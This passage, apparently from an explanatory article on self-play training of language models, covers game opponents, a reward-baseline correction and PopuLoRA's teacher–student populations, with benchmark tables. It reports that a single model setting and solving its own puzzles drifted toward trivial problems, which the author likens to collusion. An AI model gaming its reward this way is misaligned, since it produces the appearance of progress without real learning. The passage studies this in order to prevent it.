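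Any improving player would win more often against a fixed opponent, so the rising win rate is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the learner was exploiting Gemini's habits. An even score against a recent copy is also possible at any level of skill. The benchmark scores are better evidence that self-play helped more, but they can't separate the effects of content and order, because self-play changed both the opponent's style and how its strength grew over time.

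A fixed opponent can mislead in testing as well. The model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games of Pig Dice against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 1.1% of those against the models trained only on tic-tac-toe or only on poker.

One collapse in these experiments came from the learning rule rather than the opponents. In many games, one side has an advantage. If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, its average reward is +0.4, so a rule that uses the raw rewards tends to reinforce whatever the first player writes. Liu, Yu and colleagues subtract each side's own average reward. A win for the first player then counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so its rewards average zero over many games. When they removed this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With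 the correction, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

### Models that set their own problems

In another form of self-play, a model writes the problems it learns from. In Absolute Zero Reasoner (2025), a single model writes and solves short programming puzzles, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way and found that its puzzles became trivial. The model came to solve nearly every puzzle it wrote, while its programs grew simpler by all four measures the researchers tracked. By step 100, it was writing puzzles about a function that multiplies a number by three.

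This is surprising, because the reward for setting a problem favours hard ones. If the solver succeeds in a share ρ of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − ρ, or nothing if every attempt fails. But the solver earns 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, which averages 1.5ρ − 0.5. The two rewards add up to

(1 − ρ) + (1.5ρ − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5ρ,

which is highest when the model solves every attempt. Training credits the two roles separately, so it does not maximise this sum directly. Still, both roles use the same network, and easy problems suit it better overall. The result resembles the collusion that stalled some coevolving populations.

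PopuLoRA separates the roles, with four "teachers" setting problems and four "students" solving them. Each is a small set of trainable parameters attached to a shared, frozen model. The system pairs teachers and students by prioritised sampling, favouring even matches, and every ten steps it replaces the weakest quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the strongest. A teacher now gets more reward when a different learner fails, so it has no incentive to set easy problems. The students' success rates rose and fell during training instead of settling near 100%, and the problems became more complex and more varied.

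Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the results on three sets of programming problems and seven of maths problems. The table gives both averages where the teachers and students differ.

| Training | Programming | Maths | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| One model in both roles | 54.5% | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| One teacher and one student | 56.4%, 57.1% | 39.9%, 40.4% | 44.9%, 45.4% |
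| Four of each | 58.8%, 58.9% | 39.0%, 39.8% | 44.9%, 45.5% |
| Eight of each, for half as long | 56.8% | 36.5%, 36.4% | 42.6%, 42.5% |

The training included no maths problems, so the gains in maths carried over from programming. Even the model that narrowed to trivial puzzles gained about five points in maths. The population of four teachers and four students gained two or three points more, a modest difference given that the single model's overall score has a reported spread of 3.2 points either way. In the detailed results, the single model leads on two of the seven maths tests, although Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the population did better on every one.

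Most of the benefit came from separating the roles, since one teacher and one student did about as well overall as four of each. The population with four of each did clearly better on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition programming problems, solving about 27% to the single pair's 17%. It also scored higher on Minerva, one of the maths sets, at about 30% to 23%. The researchers tested the population of sixteen after only 100 steps, so its lower scores don't show that larger populations are worse.
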